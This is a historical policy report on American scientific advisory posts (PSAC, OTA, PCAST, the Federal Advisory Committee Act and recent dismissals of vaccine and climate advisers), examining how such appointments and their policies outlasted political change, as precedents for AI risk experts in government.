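# Scientists' advisory appointments in earlier technology policy as precedents for AI risk experts

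## Advisory posts, their legal basis and what counts as lasting

Governments often give scientists an official role in judging dangerous new technologies. US presidents gave scientists roles in advising on missiles and nuclear weapons, Congress on technology in general, and federal agencies on climate change. Since 2023 governments have also appointed researchers who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). How often do such appointments outlast the political conditions that led to them?

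The earlier American cases are useful because most of them have run long enough to have an ending. An advisory post, for this purpose, is a government position, paid or unpaid, that a person holds because of scientific or technical knowledge. An advisory body is a standing committee or office of such people that advises a president, a legislature or an agency. The main dates are these:

- 1957: After the Soviet Union launches the Sputnik satellite, President Eisenhower creates the post of science adviser. The adviser chairs the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a part-time committee of scientists.
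- 1972: Congress passes the Federal Advisory Committee Act and, separately, a law creating its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).
- 1973: President Nixon abolishes PSAC.
- 1974: OTA begins its work of studying the likely effects of technologies for lawmakers.
- 1976: Congress sets up the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) by law.
- 1990: President George H.W. Bush creates the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a successor to PSAC.
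- 1995: Congress stops funding OTA.
- 2009: The Environmental Protection Agency issues its endangerment finding, the decision that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. Its climate rules rest on this finding.
- 2023: Governments begin to bring AI risk researchers into official posts. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, becomes CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI by autumn 2026.
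- 2025: The White House dismisses more than 400 scientists who were working on the sixth National Climate Assessment, a federal report on climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

### Who can end an advisory post, and how fast

An executive order is the weakest legal basis for an advisory body. PCAST exists by executive order, which the president has to renew every two years, according to *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a study of the council. A new president can rescind the order on the first day in office or let it lapse. PSAC had no statutory basis either. Departments may also create committees on their own authority, and presidents sometimes close many of these at once. Orders in 1993 and 2019 each required agencies to close a third of such committees, according to the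 Congressional Research Service's briefing *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). President Biden revoked the 2019 order on January 20, 2021, the day he took office.

A statute is much harder to undo than an executive order. Both chambers of Congress must pass a repeal, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. An executive order cannot close a committee that a statute requires. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them. Presidential directives, the rarest legal basis, accounted for only 3%, including PCAST, probably the best-known of these committees. However, a statute guarantees only that a committee exists. Someone still has to fill the seats and approve the paperwork before it can do any work.

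A statute also does not supply money. Congress funds most offices one year at a time, and an office without funds closes regardless of its founding law. OTA closed this way within a single budget cycle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* notes that the law that created it was not repealed.

Political appointees can lose their jobs in a day. The president's science adviser is a White House aide and, in most administrations, also the Senate-confirmed director of OSTP, and new presidents choose their own. The *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix from the 1970s, lists six advisers between 1957 and 1973, an average of under three years each. Members of outside committees have little more security. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, they serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute, a presidential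 directive or another founding document provides otherwise. PSAC's eighteen members had staggered four-year terms, which spread out the vacancies but did not protect the members when the president abolished the committee.

Congress could once give experts who run an agency stronger protection by setting a fixed term and allowing removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. In a separate case that day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors. The Congressional Research Service expects other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in the government's name to lose the protection too (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal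 Protections*, 2026). A scientist who only gives advice has none of those powers, so the ruling does not settle whether Congress could protect such a person, but an expert commission with power to license a technology probably could no longer have the protection.

Career civil servants have had the strongest personal job protection. An agency ordinarily has to give notice before removing one, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that reviews such actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes two large exceptions. Employees gain these rights only after a qualifying period, so a recent recruit may have none, and people in "policy-determining" or "policy-advocating" posts do not have them.

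The second exception has grown. In October 2020 President Trump ordered a new category for career staff who influence policy. Biden revoked the order in 2021, Trump restored it on January 20, 2025, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published the final rule in February 2026. A White House order of June 3, 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, moved a list of posts into the category and gave agencies seven days to tell the people who held them. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) put the total at about 8,000, far below OPM's first estimate of 50,000. They include the chief of staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and two deputy directors for research at the National Institutes of Health.

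It is not yet clear how far this reaches into scientific work. The personnel agency maintains that its rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination, but unions still expect political firings, and three lawsuits were continuing in June 2026. The government interprets "policy-advocating" broadly, to include people who work with unpublished regulations or policy proposals. A government scientist who measures something probably keeps the right of appeal, but may not if they also help officials decide what to do about the measurement.

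Some advisers work under contract and never join the government. JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists, has consulted for the Defense Department since 1958 through outside research institutes. An agency can end the arrangement by not renewing the contract, and federal contracts commonly let the government stop early for its own convenience. But a contracted group can also change hosts, as JASON did in 1973, the year PSAC ended, when it moved from the Institute for Defense Analyses to the Stanford Research Institute. Half a century later, *Public advocates, private advisors* still listed it among the five expert committees that advise on the national research effort as a whole.

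### The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972

By 1970 federal advisory committees had multiplied, and a House committee concluded that the government needed a common policy for them. The Act that followed covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce. U.S. Congress' *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022) imposes four main duties.

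An advisory committee may not meet until someone has filed a charter that states its purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The committee ends after two years unless the president or the agency renews it, or a statute sets another duration. Some statutes exempt a committee from this limit, as the one behind the National Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee does, and then only new legislation can end the committee. An exempt committee still needs a new charter every two years, and the government treats it as inactive without one.

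Third, meetings must be open. The agency announces each one in advance (current regulations require at least seven days), keeps detailed minutes and lets the public see the papers. The president or the agency head can close a meeting but must give written reasons. A federal official must attend every session and may adjourn it. Fourth, membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the advice must be free of improper influence from whoever appointed the members.

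The Act has wide gaps. It exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. It does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees or those created by the National Academy of Sciences, although an agency may use an Academy committee's advice only if no agency controlled the committee. It also does not cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and such groups do much of PCAST's drafting. The openness of the full council's meetings has also varied. PCAST held eleven closed meetings in three years under George H.W. Bush. After a group of publishers sued over the secrecy, the council held one closed meeting in the next sixteen years. Under President Obama, all 46 meetings had a closed portion.

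The Federal Advisory Committee Act matters most for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and for the hundreds of outside panels that advise agencies. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) did almost all of its work before the Act took effect in January 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) belonged to Congress and was never subject to it. An AI testing centre with its own government staff is not an advisory committee, so civil service law governs its employees instead.

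For those panels, it gives a sitting adviser no right to stay but limits the government's choice of replacement. The clearest example is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and he named the first replacements two days later. Appointments had historically taken about two years, with wide consultation, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

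The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued. On March 16, 2026, a federal court found that the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced" because only 6 of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The court suspended the new appointments and every vote the new members had taken. The ruling was preliminary, and the government appealed. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the government's lawyer complained at the October 6, 2026 hearing that the committee could not meet because a court might also block any further appointments.

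A second case concerned a rival panel, the Climate Working Group, whose five scientists were picked by the energy secretary, Chris Wright, in 2025. Its July report questioned how severe global warming is. The government argued that the Act did not apply to the group, but a federal judge declared in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported.

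These constraints are real but slow, and they depend on an outside organisation with the money and legal standing to sue. The vaccine ruling came nine months after the dismissals, and the climate ruling came six months after the report was released. The Act did not keep a dismissed scientist in post in either case.

### Four outcomes that need separate counts

A political shift is a change in the party or person controlling the authority that appoints or funds the experts. For PSAC that authority was the president, so the handover from Lyndon Johnson to Richard Nixon in January 1969 was a political shift. For OTA it was Congress, so the relevant shift was the change of majority after the 1994 elections. A new president did not directly affect OTA's existence.

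Four things can survive such a shift or fail to:

- The person survives if the expert stays in post. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, left in 1969, and Nixon brought in Lee DuBridge.
- The body survives if the organisation stays. PSAC came through that same handover.
- The function survives if someone still does the work. Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, took up technology assessment from 2002, seven years after OTA closed.
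- The policy survives if the resulting decision stays in force. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, on which PSAC's scientists had advised, still binds the United States.

PSAC shows why the four need separate counts. The committee has been gone for more than fifty years, but the treaty still exists. The committee's end also did not follow a political shift, since Nixon abolished it in early 1973, after four years as president and soon after winning a second term. An advisory body that survives an election can therefore still be abolished for other reasons.

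The vaccine committee is the reverse case, a body that remained after all 17 of its expert members had gone. By October 2026 the four outcomes differed so much that the committee's survival revealed very little about the other three. The committee still existed in law, but the government itself said it could not meet, so nobody was doing its work. The childhood vaccination schedule of June 2024, which the old committee had helped to shape, was back in effect by court order.

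A falling count of advisory bodies can also overstate how much advisory work has ended. After the 1993 order, the number of advisory committees fell by a third, but government auditors found that the remaining ones had more members and higher costs. The auditors suggested that agencies had merged some committees, so part of the work had probably moved. Presidential science advice has similarly continued through repeated changes of name and founding order. Harry Truman set up a first committee in 1951, and every president since has had some form of science advisory body.

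A policy counts as lasting here if experts helped bring it about and it is still in effect after a later political shift. It can be a law, a treaty, an agency, a rule or a cancellation. Cancellations are included because talking governments out of bad projects is a large part of what technical advisers do, and a decision not to build a weapon leaves no statute to count.

### When a policy counts as the advisers' work

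"Helped" is the hardest word in that definition to pin down. Former advisers tend to remember having more influence than they did, and officials like to show that scientists support them. This report therefore credits an adviser or body with helping to shape a policy when the record shows a recommendation, a decision that followed it, and evidence that the decision-maker relied on the recommendation. That evidence may be a memo, testimony, a court record or the wording of a law.

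The third condition matters most. *Public advocates, private advisors* distinguishes an instrumental role, in which a committee gives officials advice they can use, from a symbolic one, in which its prestige lends support to what they already want. Committees can play both roles at once. PCAST members have described sounding out the White House on recommendations before issuing them, and D. Allan Bromley, who chaired the council under George H.W. Bush, sent its draft reports to Cabinet members for comment. So when a decision matches a recommendation, the officials may have shaped the advice.

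The Climate Working Group shows how the first two conditions can mislead. The department assembled the group as part of an effort to undo the endangerment finding. The group wrote a report, and a proposal to overturn the finding followed. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that sued, describes the report as the basis of that proposal. If the goal came before the advice, a citation of the report does not show that it changed anyone's mind.

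Vaccine policy is a much clearer case, because the government's reliance on its advisers is written into statute and does not have to be reconstructed from memoirs. Several federal laws name the immunization committee and tie insurance coverage to its recommendations, and for decades the CDC changed its schedule only on the committee's advice.

Most cases fall somewhere between these two, and the surviving records are incomplete. The 1972 Act requires the president to tell Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, what action will follow or why none will. This helps with PCAST but not with PSAC, whose main years came before the Act. Drafts and internal memos usually stay closed while an administration is in office. Publication dates can also be misleading. All seven PCAST reports from the first Bush presidency came out together in December 1992, a month before Bush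 left office, though the council had been advising him since 1990.

The test is therefore harder to pass for recent and confidential advice than for old advice whose archives have opened. An AI appointment from 2023 or later may fail only because the papers are still closed, and in that case "not shown" is a fairer verdict than "no influence". Passing the test establishes that the advice contributed to a decision, not that the decision would have gone the other way without it.

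## How access to the President turned advice into policy, 1957 to 1968

Many of PSAC's papers from the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson years are now open, so historians can often check whether a president relied on the committee's advice. The committee's record looks best in its first few years, when its chairman saw the president directly and had few rivals in the White House.

### From panel to president

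PSAC grew out of a committee of scientists that had, since 1951, advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that planned for a wartime economy. Eisenhower met the committee in March 1954, when hydrogen bomb tests had made a surprise attack seem much more dangerous. That meeting led to a 42-person study under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (Garwin, 2012), one of the study's panels originated the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic satellites. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, served two four-year terms on PSAC, so he knew its work well but was not a neutral witness.

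About a month after Sputnik, Eisenhower announced that Killian would be his full-time science adviser. He then moved the committee into the White House with Killian as its chairman. He could have picked someone like the physicist Edward Teller, who had led work on the hydrogen bomb, called Sputnik a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor, and wanted many more nuclear weapons. Killian and his colleagues thought that the United States was still ahead militarily and mainly needed better science and education. Eisenhower agreed, according to *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015), a historian's comparison of Eisenhower's and Obama's science policies. At least half of the committee's members were reportedly Democrats, so he did not choose them for their party.

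The eighteen or so members met for two consecutive days each month in the office building next to the White House. Most were professors or university administrators, and all had high security clearances. Panels did much of the detailed work. About a dozen existed at any time, each with 10 to 15 people. Typically only one or two people on each panel were also PSAC members. The panels had roughly 120 to 180 members at once, and several hundred over the years.

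A typical study began with a panel, which gathered evidence and wrote a report. The full committee discussed the report at a monthly meeting, and the science adviser took the result to the president or the aide handling the subject. Good timing helped. Each year, just before the president made his budget decisions, the Strategic Military Panel, which studied nuclear missiles, sent him a Top Secret memo on the Army's latest missile defence plan. The adviser could also prepare the White House for a study still under way. In July 1965 Donald Hornig, then science adviser, told Johnson's chief domestic aide in a memo that a large pollution study had a group working on the "greenhouse" effect and that he expected a draft in the autumn (DeSmog, 2024).

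Garwin recalls that PSAC did little to press for more research money, because members saw a conflict of interest in asking for it. He seems to understate how much they lobbied for their own profession, though they did much more than that. Hamblin (2010), in *Science and Technology for Every Man, Woman, and Child*, a review of several Cold War histories, says the committee played an important part in raising federal funding for universities from $127 million in 1957 to $564 million in 1964. Eisenhower's science advisers also argued successfully for a $100 million particle accelerator at Stanford.

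### NASA and the Pentagon's research chief

The creation of NASA is probably the best-documented case of PSAC's influence. Early in 1958 Eisenhower asked the committee for two papers, one explaining to the public why the government should pay for space exploration and one on how to organise it. A subcommittee under the physicist James Fisk worked on the second question, and in late February it recommended a new civilian agency built around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which did research on flight.

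Killian, the budget director and Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired a White House committee on government organisation, turned this into a memorandum for the president. Killian presented the plan at a White House meeting on March 5. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency*, which summarises the meeting's record, the group rejected both a combined civilian and military programme and one run entirely by the Defense Department. Eisenhower approved the memorandum the same day. Killian had taken part at every stage up to that approval. The administration sent a bill to Congress on April 14, and Eisenhower signed the law on July 29, about five months after the subcommittee's report.

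Accounts differ on how much persuading Eisenhower needed. Wang writes that Eisenhower first wanted the Defense Department to run the space programme, and that Killian and PSAC changed his mind by arguing that military control would restrict research and hamper cooperation with other countries. *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, a chapter of a NASA history, gives Eisenhower more of the credit. It reports that he had wanted space kept for peaceful purposes since 1954 and put the programme under the Pentagon in February 1958 only as a stopgap. Both accounts may be partly right, since Eisenhower could have wanted peaceful exploration without having decided which department should run it.

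PSAC meets the test for credit in either case, because its recommendation had a matching decision and the memorandum that Eisenhower approved was based on the subcommittee's report. But PSAC did not design the whole agency. Budget officials wanted a single head with real authority, and Congress added a committee for liaison with the military. NASA has lasted through thirteen changes of president and still exists in 2026.

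The evidence of PSAC's influence is somewhat weaker for the post of Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's civilian research chief. A 1958 law created the post and ranked it just below the secretary and deputy secretary of defense. Its holder was to supervise research that the Army, Navy and Air Force had been running in competition with one another. *Advising or Legitimizing*, a 1970s account of how officials used scientific advice, describes the post as Eisenhower's response to PSAC's recommendation. Wang says more cautiously that Eisenhower pushed the law through with PSAC's support. Eisenhower already wanted to curb the rivalry between the services, which he partly blamed for rising military budgets, so PSAC probably helped to shape a reform that he would have attempted anyway.

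The first research chief was Herbert York, a physicist and a member of PSAC. The job still exists in 2026 at the rank of under secretary. PSAC had hoped from the start to place scientific leaders inside every department. Garwin thought a White House committee was no less necessary with such leaders in place, because the president still needed people outside the departments who could judge their proposals.

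### Missile defence and nuclear tests

In November 1957, less than two months after Sputnik, the Army proposed to turn its anti-aircraft missiles into a defence against nuclear missiles. It expected this to take three years and cost $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted PSAC and declined, on the grounds that the technology was inadequate. The Strategic Military Panel explained in its yearly memos that an attacker could defeat the system with technical countermeasures or different tactics, overwhelm it with warheads, or destroy it with a small fraction of its warheads.

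Kennedy's decision not to deploy a missile defence is better evidence of influence. As a candidate in October 1960, he had attacked Eisenhower for failing to deploy one. After the election his science advisers convinced him that the technology was still not good enough, and he refused to order deployment despite continuing public pressure, according to *Advising or Legitimizing*. If that account is correct, the advisers talked him out of a position he had taken in public, so it is hard to argue that they merely lent their prestige to something he already wanted.

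Johnson also refused at first. In late 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended a system aimed at China, and he sided with his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, against it. But his main concern seems to have been the $20 billion cost, when he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, so PSAC deserves less credit for this refusal than for the earlier ones.

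PSAC helped delay the deployment of missile defenses. The policy of not deploying them lasted about ten years and survived the change of party in 1961, but it ended in 1967. The United States has operated interceptors against long-range missiles since 2004.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. Eisenhower had wanted to stop testing as early as 1954, but could not win over his administration. After Sputnik he brought Killian's group into the debate, knowing that its members were more sympathetic to a ban than Teller's supporters were. Test ban talks faltered in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, an aircraft that resulted from Killian's earlier study.

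Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had served on Eisenhower's PSAC. During the Kennedy administration's internal debates over a test ban, he argued that the United States needed enough nuclear weapons but did not need more than the Soviet Union had. Wang argues that PSAC contributed to the treaty mostly by helping to start serious negotiations, which trained scientists and diplomats to continue the work. That seems to justify giving PSAC partial credit, but it does not establish that a particular PSAC recommendation produced the 1963 agreement.

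PSAC's share of the credit for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, is harder to judge. *Tumult*, a chapter in the memoirs of Guyford Stever, science adviser to Nixon and Ford, quotes an earlier assessment that White House scientists made the first recommendations for the agency (Stever 2002). PSAC therefore plausibly deserves some credit, but this evidence doesn't show how far Kennedy or Congress relied on the scientists. Congress later abolished the agency, and the State Department took over its work in 1999.

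### Pesticides after *Silent Spring*

The committee's work on pesticides began with Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which described the damage that pesticides did to wildlife and possibly to people. Garwin had photocopied her *New Yorker* articles and handed them out at a PSAC session. When a reporter asked Kennedy whether the government would look into DDT, a widely used insecticide, he replied that it had been doing so since Carson's book. He then directed PSAC's life sciences panel to review her claims, as UNH Extension's *Silent Spring* recounts.

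The result was the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963). The panel did not want to abandon pesticides, which it credited with higher harvests and the control of diseases such as malaria. But it found that Americans not exposed at work had an average of 12 parts per million of DDT in their body fat, compared with 2 in England and Germany. It also judged the evidence that the chemicals were safe to be weaker than the evidence that they worked. For some compounds, the government had set a legal limit on residues in food without finding a dose that had no effect on animals.

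Some of the panel's recommendations were specific. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a pesticide, the manufacturer could demand registration "under protest", and the department had to grant it. The label did not show this, so buyers could not tell which products the department had refused. The panel wanted Congress to end these registrations, require an official registration number on every label and extend the law's protection to fish and wildlife. It also proposed that the government reduce the use of long-lasting toxic pesticides, with the goal of eventually eliminating them.

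In his statement at the front of the report, Kennedy said he had already asked the agencies to carry out the recommendations and prepare legislation. In 1964 Congress ended protest registrations and required registration numbers on labels. This meets all three conditions for credit, and the evidence of reliance is unusually direct. However, the Department of Agriculture had already asked for the label numbers and objected to protest registrations, so PSAC was partly supporting changes that officials already wanted. The panel itself credited Carson with making the public aware of the danger.

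American pesticide labels still carry registration numbers in 2026. The goal of eliminating long-lasting pesticides took longer to affect policy. In November 1966 George Mehren, an assistant secretary of agriculture, cited the 1963 recommendations when he asked for a new study, and the National Research Council set up a committee to carry it out. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Nine years of research and legal argument had followed the recommendations by then, so PSAC's contribution to the ban is harder to isolate.

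### The carbon dioxide warning of 1965

*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a 1965 report by the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), covered pollution as a whole, from sewage to soil. Its proposals included special taxes on polluters. One appendix dealt with carbon dioxide. The oceanographer Roger Revelle chaired the five-member group that wrote the appendix, and the measurements of another member, Charles David Keeling, were central to its argument.

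The group had nearly continuous readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and from the South Pole, which showed that carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36% between 1958 and 1963. It compared this rise with the amount released from coal, oil and gas, and worked out that about half of the released gas was staying in the atmosphere. It then projected that carbon dioxide would be 14% higher by 2000 if fuel use stayed at the 1959 level, and 30% higher if fuel use grew by 5% a year. The group used 25% as its working figure. It cited a calculation that this much extra gas could warm the earth's surface by between 0.6°C and 4°C, depending on what happened to water vapour, but warned that the method probably overstated the effect.

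Revelle's group forecast a rise of 14% to 30% by 2000, counting from the 19th century. On that baseline, the actual rise was close to 30%, at the top of the range. People have sometimes checked the forecast against the wrong baseline. The Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015), for example, compares the range with a rise of 15.5% measured from 1965, which would put the outcome near the bottom.

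The appendix recommended several more decades of precise measurement and further study of how the oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide, but it did not recommend burning less fuel. It also proposed exploring ways to cool the earth deliberately, for instance by spreading small reflecting particles over the sea. The group estimated that a 1% change in the earth's reflectivity might cost about $500 million a year.

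Johnson published the report and asked departments to consider its recommendations and tell him how the government could respond. His request was weaker than Kennedy's order on pesticides, and Johnson's statement did not mention carbon dioxide. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the report's appendix on carbon dioxide the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers. It was a good warning, but no decision to limit emissions followed. The measurements at Mauna Loa continued for decades, as the group had urged, but they had begun before PSAC took up the subject, so their continuation alone does not show that the committee changed policy.

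### Advice that presidents refused

PSAC advised Kennedy against sending people to the Moon because of the enormous cost, as Hornig, who was then a member, recalls in Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser*. Members had helped to found NASA and did not oppose space research, but they thought crewed exploration was a very poor use of the money. Kennedy went ahead. He cared about more than scientific value for money, and his scientists had no special authority on what beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was worth.

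Hamblin, drawing on Wang's work, reports that PSAC's members were deeply sceptical of Johnson's reliance on superior technology to win the Vietnam War. But the committee also worked on that technology. Garwin describes three of its panels, on naval warfare, military aircraft and Vietnam, as intensively involved. They helped originate the use of radio navigation to place sensors at known positions and aim bombs relative to them. Johnson could use this technical help and ignore the scientists' doubts that better equipment could win the war.

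### Scepticism or truth to power

Wang sees an attitude he calls technological scepticism behind much of this record. PSAC's scientists understood weapons and machines well enough to know their limits, and they doubted that technology could solve political problems. On this view, the committee was most useful when it told a president what would not work. In a newspaper essay, *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (2007), Wang gives the $1 billion spent on a nuclear-powered bomber as an example of the waste the scientists feared.

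This attitude suited Eisenhower well, because he wanted to limit military spending and distrusted the alliance of armed forces and arms manufacturers that he later called the military-industrial complex. It suited Kennedy's Moon programme and Johnson's war much less. Wang's argument therefore explains both the committee's early success and its later trouble, because the members kept raising doubts but later presidents were less pleased to hear them.

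PSAC and its advisers also promoted a great deal of technology, which is one objection to Wang's account of their scepticism. Stever's memoir credits the White House scientists with recommending better long-range missiles, earlier warning of attack, improved submarine detection and spy satellites. Garwin adds drones and a forerunner of satellite navigation. Wang can answer most of this objection, since the scepticism he describes means judging each project on its merits, not opposing new technology. But in that broad sense, the term covers almost any competent technical advice, and is more informative about PSAC's opposition to crewed spaceflight than about its recommendation of solid-fuel missiles.

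Gregg Herken's history of presidential science advice, *Cardinal Choices* (1992), has become associated with a different picture, of scientists "speaking truth to power". In the simplest version of this picture, scientists give honest advice and obstinate politicians ignore it. Hamblin cites critics, including Bruce L. R. Smith and Michael Sherry, who said that Herken had oversimplified the scientists' role.

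PSAC told Kennedy that his campaign position on missile defence was wrong and that the Moon landing was a mistake. Disagreement like this was less typical of the Eisenhower years, because Eisenhower had picked scientists whose views were close to his own. He also changed how they thought. George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian as science adviser in 1959, later wrote that he had at first seen himself as a technician who carried out other people's policies. His conversations with Eisenhower made him more interested in what the policies were for.

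Wang's account seems the better guide overall because it gives due weight to the president's own preferences, but it does not fully explain the 1960s. Kennedy followed PSAC's advice on missile defence and pesticides, yet Hamblin reads Wang's book as dating the steady erosion of the committee's influence from Kennedy's presidency.

### Why influence fell before Nixon

The science adviser lost influence partly because the White House acquired other experts on national security, the subject that had made the job important. Stever writes that under Eisenhower the science adviser and PSAC were virtually the only forces on national security in the White House. This is probably an exaggeration, since Eisenhower also had a National Security Council. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, greatly enlarged that council's staff, and military questions increasingly went to them.

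In a 1969 letter to PSAC, Garwin gave the example of Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for Bundy. Cooper told one of PSAC's panels that while he was in the White House, he had not known the committee existed, although it met in the same building and three of its panels were studying the war at the time. Garwin concluded that PSAC's involvement in many issues had been "almost accidental".

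Wiesner needed more staff, so he created the Office of Science and Technology under Kennedy. The office supported PSAC's panels. Congress paid for the office and could question its work, but could not question the science adviser, who ran it, about advice to the president. Stever says the arrangement sometimes caused confusion but worked.

PSAC's agenda also became broader. The committee had built its reputation on questions such as whether missiles should use solid or liquid fuel, which engineers could settle with tests and calculations. By the mid-1960s it was also studying pollution, transport and food, where the evidence was often less decisive and any recommendation affected many more interests. Stever thinks that this weakened the committee. He is probably right on the whole, but the pesticides report shows that advice on a broader subject could still be specific. That panel asked for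 definite changes to a particular law, a department already supported some of them, and the president was facing public pressure to act.

The alarm over Sputnik was fading as well. *Advising or Legitimizing* argues that the crisis of 1957 had given the scientists their exceptional influence, which in some cases exceeded that of the Joint Chiefs. Ten years later the United States was clearly ahead in missiles and space, and the public was less worried. Johnson and his political staff were also losing confidence in their scientists as the Vietnam War continued.

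In 1967 the Joint Chiefs and leading members of Congress were pressing for a missile defence. McNamara made a last attempt to stop it by inviting every past and present science adviser and Pentagon research chief to tell Johnson what they thought. All except John Foster, the research chief at the time, advised against deployment. Johnson was unmoved, and on September 18 McNamara himself announced a "light" system to protect against Chinese missiles. In the same speech he cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a larger system aimed at the Soviet Union, but did not mention that all of them except Foster had opposed the light one too.

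## Public dissent, lost access and the abolition of 1973

From late 1967 several scientists who had advised presidents in private began to oppose the government in public, first over missile defence and then over a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973. Many scientists concluded that he was punishing them, and they were probably partly right.

### Missile defence becomes a public dispute

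The past and serving advisers gave Johnson their views at a meeting on January 4, 1967. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, took the notes (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, 1967). McNamara said Johnson could do nothing, build a "thin" system against Chinese or accidentally launched missiles for about $4.2 billion, or try to protect 25 cities from a Soviet attack. He thought the third option would cost $40 billion over ten years.

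Every science adviser opposed the large system. Kistiakowsky said that it would end all hope of arms control, and that a thin system would create irresistible pressure for a bigger one. He wanted a major diplomatic effort first. Wiesner had spent much of his career on defensive systems and concluded that the offence would always win. York, the former Pentagon research chief, advised doing nothing for the time being.

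The scientists were less united about the thin system than later accounts suggest. Killian was not persuaded that the country needed one, but he called it the most sensible choice if politics required a first step. Hornig leaned towards accepting one if it would help negotiations with the Soviet Union. Rostow recorded no statement from Foster, the serving research chief, or from Harold Brown, a former one. Johnson summed up the scientists' advice as no, but that if the government built anything, it should be the thin system, which might help the negotiations. When he chose the thin system that September, he went against most of his advisers but did not reject everything they had told him.

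Wiesner saw no technical case for the decision and thought Johnson was protecting himself before an election. Four days before McNamara's announcement, Nixon had threatened to make the lack of a missile defence a campaign issue. In an interview that Elinor Langer published as *Presidential Advisors* (1971), Wiesner said he stopped working within the government after the decision and began to oppose the system openly.

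In March 1968 Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe published the technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin (2022) describes the article as a public summary of work he and Bethe had done on PSAC's panels since 1957. The article was partly based on an earlier talk, which Bethe said he had spent ten days on the telephone urging defence officials to clear.

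A year later a Senate subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee held hearings on the system, which Nixon had inherited by then. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against it. They argued that even Chinese missiles could get through, and that deployment was unnecessary and could start a new arms race with the Soviet Union. The debate increasingly focused on the first argument, which opponents hoped would persuade senators of any political views.

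On March 14, 1969, Nixon announced his own version, called Safeguard. It was basically Johnson's system with the missile sites moved away from the cities, where residents had objected to having nuclear weapons nearby. Its main purpose was now to protect American missile bases.

The administration also needed independent scientists who would support Safeguard. William Fulbright, who chaired the full Foreign Relations Committee, challenged the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to name some who did not work for the Pentagon or its contractors. Laird named eight. Gore invited four of them, and three testified. They endorsed deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, both physicists, saw Safeguard as a step towards defending the whole population, a goal Nixon had just rejected. The third witness, Gordon MacDonald, was a member of PSAC. Almost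 all the other members thought Safeguard made no sense, but the administration asked them to keep that view confidential.

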